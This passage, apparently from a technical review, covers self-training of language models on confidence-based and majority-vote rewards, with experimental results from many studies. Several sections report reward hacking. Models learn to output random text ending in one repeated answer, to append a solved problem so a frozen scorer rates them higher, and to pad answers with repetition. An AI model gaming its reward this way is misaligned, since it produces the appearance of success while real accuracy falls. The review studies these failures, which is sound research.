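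Each part of the method also made only a modest difference in the last round, where the win rate was 22.7% without the agreement loss and 22.4% without the filter.

### Confidence in the answer or in the reasoning

For questions with short final answers, a model can choose winners by majority vote, as in self-consistency preference optimization (2024). The vote counts only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning can still win.

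Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, therefore ask the model whether the reasoning is correct as well. They multiply the probability of "True" for the reasoning by the probability of "True" for the answer, and prefer the solution with the higher product. Their method, CORE-PO, keeps the reference model fixed throughout training. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tests:

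| Method | Grade-school maths | School science | Graduate science | Hard competition maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training, one answer | 84.2% | 84.5% | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| No training, vote of eight | 89.6% | 86.6% | 34.3% | 25.6% |
| Trained on votes, one answer | 85.7% | 86.0% | 33.7% | 25.1% |
| CORE-PO, one answer | 86.8% | 87.5% | 35.5% | 24.6% |

Training on votes improved the model's single answers on every test, but never made them more accurate than a vote among eight of the untrained model's answers. This fits the earlier account of sharpening. CORE-PO did better than that vote on the two science tests, where multiple-choice questions make it easy to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. It did worse than the vote on both kinds of mathematics.

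CORE-PO also made the model more overconfident. On the school science questions, its average confidence in its own reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Jang and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge the reasoning, and the share it rated correct rose from 79.2% to only 81.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy thus grew from about 5 points to more than 13. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that miscalibrated confidence could reinforce wrong reasoning.

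The model's confidence was nevertheless useful when Jang and colleagues combined it with correct answers. They trained the same model on the science questions with a reward for correct final answers. Its reasoning was correct only 73.6% of the time, less than before training, because it tended to discuss every option at length and make mistakes along the way. When they added confidence in the reasoning to the reward, that figure rose to 81.9%. The answer key ruled out solutions with wrong final answers, and the model's confidence helped to choose among the remaining solutions.

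### Softening doubtful labels and discounting doubtful judgements

Other methods try to limit the harm from labels the model is unsure about. *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with a small set of human labels, about 3% of a large preference dataset, and trains a model on them with DPO. The model then labels new pairs by implicit reward, and SPA softens the labels that look least certain. This reduces the effect of near ties, but a wrong label with a large margin looks certain, so SPA leaves it unchanged.

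Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. In their method, COSE, one model writes questions, rates them, answers them and judges the answers. Each update to the answering role has the weight

w = v × c₁ × c₂, limited to the range from 0.1 to 1

where v is the model's rating of the question, c₁ is its confidence while rating the question, and c₂ is its confidence while judging the answer. Confidence here is one minus the token entropy divided by its largest possible value, averaged over the text of the judgement.

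Under that definition, confidence can stay high even when the judge is unsure. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the largest possible entropy is about 11.9. If the judge is split evenly between "correct" and "incorrect", the entropy at that token is 0.69 and the confidence is still 0.94. Averaging over the judgement's other tokens can bring it even closer to 1. In practice, v may affect the weight more than either confidence term does.

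COSE raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on ten reasoning tests from 54.6 to 62.5, compared with 59.3 to 60.3 for three other self-training methods. Wei and colleagues report much larger gains for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which went from 30.0 to 82.7 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Confidence weighting can't explain most of the smaller model's improvement, because its average on the ten tests rose from 46.6 to 80.7 without the weights and to 85.4 with the full method. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve on GPQA, so the large gains are a poor guide to what confidence weighting can do. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated training on confidently wrong judgements may still reinforce errors.

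### Choosing labels that fit together

All these methods judge each pair or answer mostly on its own. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) instead choose labels for a whole set of examples together, using a method they call internal coherence maximisation. The program starts with a few random labels and repeatedly adds or changes one. It favours labels that the model can predict from the other labelled examples, and penalises logical contradictions, such as marking A as better than B and B as better than A. The model then trains on the finished set.

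This can correct an isolated mistake, because a label that doesn't fit the others lowers the score. On tasks that included checking solutions to grade-school mathematics, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. But labels based on the same misconception can also fit together well. The method also requires the model to have a clear concept of the quality being judged. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the poems indicated that preference.

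## Does training in order of the model's confidence leave its mistakes uncorrected?

A developer can take preference labels from outside the model and use the model's confidence only to decide which pairs to train on first. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to hard ones. The developer can fix the order in advance, for example by sentence length, or base it on the learner's own loss as training proceeds, which is called self-paced learning.

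The usual self-paced rule admits an example only when its loss is below a threshold λ, which rises during training. DPO's loss on a pair with margin m is −log σ(m), so the rule admits the pair when

m > −log(e^λ − 1)

With λ at 0.5, a pair enters training only if its margin is above 0.43, so the model must already rank it as labelled. A pair with a margin of −2, which would get a large weight in plain DPO, is left out until λ passes 2.13. Since every margin starts at zero, the first ranking has to come from an earlier training run.

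If training stops before λ is high enough to include the late pairs, the model never trains on them, and the ordering acts as a filter, like the confidence thresholds used with classifiers.

### Three reasons a pair can be hard

A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong, because the model lacks the skill to tell the answers apart, or because the model holds a mistaken view that the label would correct. The loss depends only on the margin, so all three causes can produce the same loss.

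*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of preference pairs that vary in difficulty for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In one of the hardest, the task is to punctuate a sentence. The rejected answer is the punctuated sentence, while the chosen one adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, so the label is probably wrong. In a somewhat easier pair, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is correct, but one comparison may not teach a small model to add such numbers.

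Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs. Ten have the wrong label, 15 have a right label that corrects an error of the model, and on the other 75 the label is right and the model already agrees. A developer drops the 30 hardest pairs, under one of two assumptions:

- **Own ranking.** The model's own margins determine difficulty, and it ranks the ten mislabelled pairs correctly. All 25 pairs that contradict it are therefore among the 30 hardest.
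- **Trained copies.** Copies of the model, trained on other pairs from the same dataset, determine difficulty. Ten of the 15 corrections concern one misconception, which the copies unlearn from similar pairs. Six of the ten wrong labels also follow a pattern, such as favouring longer answers, and the copies learn that too. Only nine of the 25 pairs still look hard.

| | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Corrections | Other pairs |
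| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before dropping | 100 | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Own ranking | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Trained copies | 70 | 6 | 10 | 54 |

With the model's own ranking, every remaining label is right, but none contradicts the model. Training may still go better than before, because the ten wrong labels would have had large weights. Ranking with trained copies keeps two thirds of the corrections, but only lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 8.6%. If the labeller shares the model's misconceptions, the model's own ranking does worse, because those wrong labels look easy and stay in.

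Putting the 30 hardest pairs last, instead of dropping them, would keep all 15 corrections, provided that training reaches them.

### What dropping hard pairs gains and loses

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, resembles the case with trained copies. They split the dataset into random halves, train a DPO model on each half and compute its loss on the other half. They do this three times, so each pair gets losses from three models, which they average. They then train a fresh copy of the starting model on the easiest half of the pairs, from easy to hard.

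The experiments used UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs whose labels come from AI ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, dropping the harder half of the pairs raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. The training order contributed little, since shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results.

A later test found a much smaller benefit. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3 with Selective DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The raw win rate rose from 16.8% with plain DPO to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO, their method, tends to favour longer responses.

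Dropping hard pairs also lowered scores on grade-school mathematics for all four models that Gao and colleagues tested. Mistral's accuracy was 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised it to 28.6%. Some of the fall occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Gao and colleagues also attribute the fall to the missing pairs, since mathematics is common among the hard ones. Of their results, this one comes closest to showing that the filter removes useful corrections.

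### Are the hard pairs mislabelled?

To test for label noise, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-7K, a smaller and cleaner dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. But flipping every label in a group helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If a quarter were wrong, flipping would leave three quarters wrong, so the test can't rule out substantial noise.

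A more selective test used ArmoRM, an outside reward model, to find likely mislabeled pairs in UltraFeedback and flip their labels. This raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama-3, far less than dropping the hard pairs did. The errors ArmoRM can detect therefore explain little of the gain from dropping hard pairs, though ArmoRM may miss many others.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are beyond the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7K and estimated the best share of pairs to keep, which was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Larger models may learn from harder pairs, but label noise could produce the same pattern. A larger model ranks more of the correctly labelled pairs correctly, so the wrong labels are more concentrated among the hardest pairs and can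 be removed by dropping fewer pairs.

### What happens when the hard pairs stay in

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite. They score pairs with a separate, already preference-tuned Llama-3 model and keep only the 10% with the smallest margins, which they call implicit reward gaps. For any one scoring model, DPO's loss rises as the margin falls, so these are the pairs that Gao and colleagues would drop first.

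They argue that a pair with a margin near zero gives a larger gradient than one with a large positive margin. But the method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it selects those with strongly negative margins before those near zero. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, it disagrees with the label on every selected pair. Disagreement above 10% seems likely, because the implicit reward in the DICE experiments disagreed with GPT-4o on about 30% of pairs.

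Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on four datasets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Smallest 10% of margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about one point on every dataset. Most of their larger lead over the full Skywork set did not come from the selection, because a random tenth of the pairs also beat the full set.

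The same selection did badly on reasoning. Qi and colleagues trained a small reward model on Skywork pairs selected this way, and it ranked 61.4% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 63.4% after training on random pairs and 83.5% after training on the full set. On SHP, halving the selection to the smallest 5% of margins lowered the overall RewardBench score from 70.6% to 62.8%. Wrong labels among the pairs with the smallest margins could explain the drop, but so could the smaller number of pairs, and Qi and colleagues didn't test a random 5%.

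Pang and colleagues keep the hard pairs but use a different loss for them. They define difficulty by the gap between the AI ratings of the two answers, where a smaller gap means a harder pair. They first ran DPO on three subsets of 5,000 pairs each, and performance fell as the gaps got smaller. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen answers in the remaining 7,387 pairs by raising their average token log-probability.

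Imitation never trains the model to make a rejected answer less likely, so it avoids the squeezing effect. A wrong label should also do little harm here, because the rater considered the two answers almost equally good.

MixDPO raised Llama-3's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, it scored 16.6%, below plain DPO's 20.4%. The AlpacaEval 2 gain also depended on sending few pairs to the second stage. When Pang and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 1, the win rate fell to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%.

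Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, keep every pair and the DPO loss, and change only the order. They measure two kinds of difficulty:

1. For each prompt, the reference model writes ten answers, and a separate model computes the perplexity of each. A wide spread marks a difficult prompt.
2. For each pair, GPT-4 or a reward model scores both answers. A small absolute difference marks a difficult pair.

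Dividing each scale into three gives a grid of nine cells. Training starts with simple prompts and clear preferences and moves diagonally towards complex prompts and near ties. These are the length-adjusted win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2:

| Order of training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 28.6% |
| Nine stages with pairs assigned at random | 27.8% |
| By prompt difficulty | 29.3% |
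| By pair difficulty | 32.1% |
| By both | 35.1% |
| By both, self-paced | 35.6% |

The random stages show that the gain comes from the order, not from dividing training into stages. Ordering by both measures also raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 40.1% to 45.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained most over plain DPO on complex prompts with near ties, so leaving the hard pairs until last didn't prevent it from improving on hard material.

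Swapping the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change a pair's place in this order. This meets the condition Abas and colleagues set for a safe weight, so the fixed order can't systematically delay labels that contradict the model, or labels that are wrong. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the curriculum lost 0.30 points on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, while plain DPO lost 0.47. Li, Geng and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to "natural noise filtering", but the flipped pairs are spread evenly over the stages, so it must have another cause.

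The self-paced version does use the model's own loss. After each stage, it measures how much the loss on held-out pairs has fallen in each remaining cell, then trains on the cell where it fell most. A cell full of confident mistakes could therefore be left until last, but the model would still train on it. In practice, the order was close to the fixed one, and the extra half point is within the variation between runs. Each cell also holds thousands of pairs, so one misconception would hardly affect the cell's average loss.

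### Who measured the difficulty?

| Study | Source of the difficulty score | Treatment of hard pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Copies of the starting model, tuned on other pairs from the dataset | Drop them |
| Qi and colleagues | A separate preference-tuned model | Keep only the hardest |
| Pang and colleagues | AI ratings supplied with the dataset | Imitate the chosen answers |
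| Li, Geng and colleagues | Outside scores, and the spread of the reference model's answers | Train on them last |

The source of the scores may not explain the disagreement over whether to drop hard pairs. Only Gao and colleagues recommend dropping them, and only their scores come from close relatives of the model in training, but Pang and colleagues used outside ratings and still found that small-gap pairs were bad for DPO. Different models also tend to find the same pairs hard. Gao and colleagues saw similar learning orders across four models, and Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different scoring models. An outside model may therefore share many of the errors of the model in training.

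Label noise doesn't explain the disagreement either, since all four studies used UltraFeedback. But it may affect how much dropping hard pairs helps. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on Argilla-7K.

The studies disagree partly because they define "hard" differently. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with small rating gaps tend to have higher held-out losses, but Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's rating gaps overlapped heavily between easy and difficult pairs. On the 60/40 question, a rater might give the right answer R nine points and the wrong answer W two. This large gap makes the pair easy, so Pang and colleagues would train on it early. But the model prefers W, so a filter based on the model's own ranking could remove the pair. Only a score that depends on the model's ranking can single out the pairs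 that correct it.

The comparisons between methods don't settle whether training in order of confidence leaves mistakes uncorrected. Qi and colleagues report better results than Selective DPO on all four datasets, but they let it use 10% of the pairs instead of half. They also describe it as selecting pairs by reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Gao and colleagues' method works. None of the four studies identified specific mistakes in the starting model and checked whether training corrected them, and their win rates can't show whether it did.

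### When difficulty changes during training

A difficulty score can also become outdated as the model learns. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, studied this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. They measured difficulty by counting how many of the current model's eight answers to a problem matched an answer key. A problem affected training only if that count fell within the current range. The staged version started with problems that had five to seven correct answers and moved to harder ranges as progress levelled off.

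| Training | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
| --- | --- |
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
| Easy to hard, in an order fixed at the start | 65.2% |
| Always three to five correct out of eight | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to two to four correct | 65.9% |
| Staged, then 100 more updates at one to three correct | 64.1% |

Moderately hard problems helped, but harder ones undid the gain in all three runs. The differences are small, although the first three rows show the best test accuracy at any point in training, which favours them over the staged version. Every group in the hardest range contains both right and wrong answers, so a lack of contrast within groups doesn't explain the final drop. Li, Chen and Lu don't identify the cause.

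They also tracked 1,495 problems through ordinary GRPO training. Of the 270 that started in the middle range, only 56 were there at the end. The overall ranking changed much less (the correlation between the initial and final orders was 0.81), which may be why the fixed order still worked fairly well.

The staged version may do little for the model's most confident mistakes. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly in only 5% of samples. Eight samples would contain two to four correct answers about 6% of the time, and one to three about 34% of the time. Unless training on other problems first raised its success rate, this problem would seldom be included before the hardest range. The best results came before training reached that range. If the developer replaced the answer key with a majority vote, and the wrong samples all gave the same answer, the problem would appear to have a success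 rate of about 95% and be classed among the easiest.

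## What happens when confidence itself is the reward?

In reinforcement learning without an answer key, the reward comes only from the model's own outputs, not from a person or another model. This setup is the clearest test of how confidence affects a model, because nothing else determines the direction of the update.

Feedback arrives faster with this method than with preference tuning. Within a round of self-labelled DPO, the pairs and labels stay fixed while the model changes. Reinforcement learning samples and scores new answers at every step, so each change in the model affects the next reward.

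Some of these conclusions also apply to DPO. For a given reward, both methods have the same KL-penalised optimum, so the arithmetic of growing odds applies to both. In both, a signal the model assigns itself can also rank wrong answers above right ones. The speed of the damage and the best training settings may differ, because DPO trains on stored pairs. These experiments also provide little evidence about using confidence to weight or order human labels, since those labels add outside information.

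### The successes of 2025

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of a test without giving them the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. The program then uses 32 of the responses for a GRPO update with a majority-vote reward. These are accuracies in per cent on the same questions before and after training:

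| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME is a hard mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as it did when trained on the same questions with the correct answers. But the gains depend on the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that 30 steps of the same method raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 16.3 points on MATH-500 but only 3.0 points on SynLogic, where its accuracy started at 2.2%.

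Training also made models more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, which sharpening on each question separately can't do. He and colleagues found that 68.1% of the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers were correct, while a vote among 1,024 answers from the untrained model was correct on 50.8% of questions. (They say the test was AIME 2024, but Zuo and colleagues report 68.1% for AMC, an easier competition.) He and colleagues conclude that training made the model more capable. Learning on one question must have improved the votes on others.

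Some of that learning may have been about the form of the responses more than the mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty was what held it back. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens with a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After the model was trained on those problems, its responses to them averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy was 71.2%.

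The main experiments with Intuitor, the self-certainty method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used 7,500 mathematics problems and gave these results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reward | Grade-school maths | MATH500 | Writing code | Predicting code output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
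| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty gave slightly worse results on mathematics than rewarding answers that matched the answer key, but better results on code, which the model hadn't trained on. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school mathematics. Much of that gain came from learning to give a usable response, because the model had initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

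Entropy minimisation also returned in 2025, as a reward for low token entropy. He and colleagues list two methods that use it, EM-RL and RENT. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* compared this reward with self-certainty. Self-certainty gave steady improvement, while the low-entropy reward led to collapse, in which the self-assigned reward keeps rising as true accuracy falls.

*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to maximise the probability that two of its responses are identical. This probability is the sum of the squares of all response probabilities. With two possible responses at 60% and 40%, it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and it reaches 1 only if the model always writes the same thing. The method, RLSC, used only 10 or 20 training steps on the AIME 2024 questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to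 26.7% on AIME 2024, or from four correct answers to eight.

It isn't clear that confidence produced this gain. The smoothed version of the loss for a sampled response is

loss = −(p_old + α) × log p

where p_old is the response's probability before the update and α is a constant such as 0.1. For any long response, p_old is close to zero, so the weight is almost exactly 0.1 whether the model was confident in it or not. Rewarding all samples equally has no direction on average, which leaves mostly chance to decide what the model learns. Without α, the differences in probability would matter a great deal.

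### Why wrong labels can give mostly right rewards

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on only 37% of questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found a reward accuracy of 92%, meaning 92% of responses received the reward that a correct answer key would have given. When the majority answer used as the label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

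Suppose a model gives the wrong answer W in 17% of samples and the right answer R in 5%, with other wrong answers scattered across the remaining 78%. W wins the vote. The reward is wrong for every W and R sample and right for the rest, so reward accuracy is 78%. The 60/40 question has no other answers, so reward accuracy there is zero.

An update can therefore be harmful even when reward accuracy is high. In the 17% example, every positive reward goes to W. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which gives W a score of about +2.2 and pushes every other answer, including R, down slightly with a score of −0.45. The many correct zeros don't indicate which answer is right, so the useful positive rewards have to come from questions where the vote is right.

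### Random rewards also helped

A reward can raise test scores even if it contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. RLSC raised the same model's accuracy on the same problems by 21.2 points. The experiments differ in their prompts and training, so this doesn't prove that confidence contributed nothing to RLSC, but a gain of that size is only weak evidence that confidence helped.

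The survey describes three competing explanations. The first is clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, upward pushes on a token at 0.02 stop counting once it passes 0.024. A token at 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so upward pushes on it always count, while downward pushes stop counting below 0.72. Random rewards could therefore reinforce whatever the model already does, such as Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy.

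The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. In one study the survey cites, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a test the model couldn't have seen.

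The third explanation is the strength of the starting model. According to this view, clipping bias is too small to matter, and gains also appear in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) similarly argues that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour a model already produces. It found that the effect depended on the starting model and the information in the prompt.

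*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, but some early successes are more convincing than others. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 from majority votes, and this is harder to dismiss because Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Memorised mathematics can't easily explain Intuitor's gains in code, and random rewards caused collapse when its developers tried them.

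### Early gains, then collapse

Many of the early runs were also short. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer with a majority-vote reward, using 16 questions per step and 32 responses per question. They tested it on three other sets of competition problems.

Peak accuracy was about double the starting model's with each of three training sets. With two of them, it roughly matched the peak from training with an answer key. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with an answer key, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed, while training with the answer key kept improving the model. Training on one of the easier sets for more than two passes also led to collapse.

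When accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly rose. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

The earlier calculations for a single question don't predict this collapse. In them, the model settles on the answer it favours for each question, not on one answer for all questions. Ding notes that this kind of collapse appears only when training uses many problems.

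Shafayat and colleagues avoided this problem by computing all the votes once, with the starting model, and storing them as labels. Training was then stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak with live votes. Under this method, a model that gives the same answer everywhere is rewarded only on questions with that label. But wrong labels stay wrong, so the model can still learn W on the 60/40 question.

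Keeping the source of the reward fixed doesn't always help. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, a frozen copy of the starting model computed the self-certainty of new responses. After about 100 steps, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by appending an already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. The paper's method, Intuitor, normally uses a scorer that changes along with the model, and that scorer didn't have this problem. A stored label is only compared with the final answer, but a frozen scorer rates any text, so a model can learn to add text that raises its score.

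### Tuning postpones the decline

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, tuning the settings separately for each of five kinds of reward, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. When the reward came from majority votes, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training with an answer key. Reward accuracy and test accuracy then fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising.

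They changed one setting at a time. The results for the majority-vote reward were as follows:

| Setting | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Sampling temperature 0.6 or 0.8 | labels soon became unstable |
| Sampling temperature 1.2 | stable for longer, but a lower peak |
| 64 questions per update | most stable |
| One question per update | collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty with β = 0.005 | collapse about 40 steps later, with more variation |
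| 8 responses per question | no collapse in one pass through the data |
| 16 responses | collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 responses | collapse within 180 steps |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The number of questions per update matters because the program generates responses for 64 questions at a time. If it updates the model after every question, most updates use responses and votes from an earlier version of the model.

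Larger votes caused earlier collapse because they more accurately estimate what the model prefers, even when it prefers the wrong answer. On the 60/40 question, the right answer wins 29% of eight-sample votes but only 13% of 32-sample votes. Smaller votes have more random errors, and some of these favour the right answer.

He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

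### Each formula has its own failure

The five rewards failed in three ways:

| Reward for one response | Formula | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most frequent one, otherwise 0 | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | −(1/(nV)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v)) | slow decline |
| Probability | p₁(y₁) × … × pₙ(yₙ) | very short answers |
| Average log-probability | (1/n) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | repetition |
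| Negative token entropy | (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) | repetition |

The probability reward is the product of the token probabilities, which are all below 1, so every extra token lowers it. A response of 200 tokens with probability 0.9 each scores about seven in ten billion, while one of 20 tokens with probability 0.7 each scores about eight in ten thousand. The short response gets about a million times the reward despite its lower probability per token, so training removes the reasoning first.

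Averaging over tokens removes this penalty but creates the opposite problem, because a model can dilute its uncertain tokens with predictable ones. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.40. If the model adds 800 tokens of a repeated phrase with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average falls to 0.088, which greatly improves the reward without changing the solution. Average log-probability can rise in the same way.

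A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answers, so length and repetition don't affect it directly. The model can raise it only by making its answers agree, and this takes longer to do damage.

The slow decline under self-certainty is harder to derive. This reward is also an average over tokens, and the frozen-scorer experiment shows that extra text can raise it. He et al. suggest that comparing each prediction with a uniform distribution is less aggressive than maximising probability directly. In their runs, self-certainty was hardly affected by the number of responses or the update size, but it improved the model less than other rewards did.

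### Is collapse inevitable?

He and colleagues call eventual collapse inevitable and a fundamental limitation. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that tuning the usual settings postpones collapse under these rewards in fairly small models. Self-certainty with a KL penalty was a partial exception, since it didn't collapse during the run.

The KL test was also too weak to be conclusive. With a fixed reference model, more updates alone don't cause cumulative collapse, as *SIMIT* (2026) also concludes, but the model still becomes nearly certain unless β is fairly large. At β = 0.005, the optimum multiplies the favoured answer's odds by e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. A β near 1 would limit this increase, but it would presumably also prevent most of the early gains.

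Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong an opposing force must be to prevent collapse. In one of their models, the reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and a term of strength c pulls all n possible answers towards equal probability. Below c = 1/n, the model ends up favouring a single answer. Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving all answers equally often. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

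For ten possible answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28. Suppose W starts at 60% and R at almost 40%. With c at 0.05, W settles at about 95% and R falls to about 0.5%, the same as each of the eight answers that the model almost never gave. With c above 0.28, every answer ends at 10%, and the model's original preferences are lost. Hwang and Hwang prove that a term which treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep R among the samples but can't make R overtake W.

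A bonus for rare answers works similarly. Suppose a response receives a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority, plus c times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the group. If seven of eight responses agree, the dissenting response's bonus is larger by c × log 7, or 1.95c, so it receives the higher total reward only if c is above 0.51. This matches the paper's general threshold of 1/log(G − 1) for groups of G responses. The threshold is two to three times higher if the program adds the bonus after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so a bonus that is large enough in one program may be too small in another.

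In a test on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, such a bonus prevented collapse when it was placed before the division. It also raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples, but it lowered the accuracy of single answers compared with ordinary majority-vote training. Using the additional correct answers would still require a way to pick them from the samples.

Other work from 2026 changes the reward or intervenes during training. *SARL* (2026) maps the steps in a response and rewards maps in which closely related steps form clusters with short paths between them. It reports stable training and mathematics results that match or exceed those from training with an answer key. Its reward doesn't measure confidence, so these results don't refute the claim about confidence rewards. It can also reward a well-organised argument that is wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating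 the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the majority vote but monitors each question and intervenes as the leading answer becomes fixed.

Combining several rewards may prevent some failures that a single reward allows. Repetition, for example, raises average log-probability but lowers the probability of the whole response. A confident wrong answer of ordinary length, however, can still score well on both measures and on a majority vote. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that the rule for combining rewards can push a model towards unwanted behaviour, even outside label-free training. It also notes that reward models used together share systematic errors, so combining them reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

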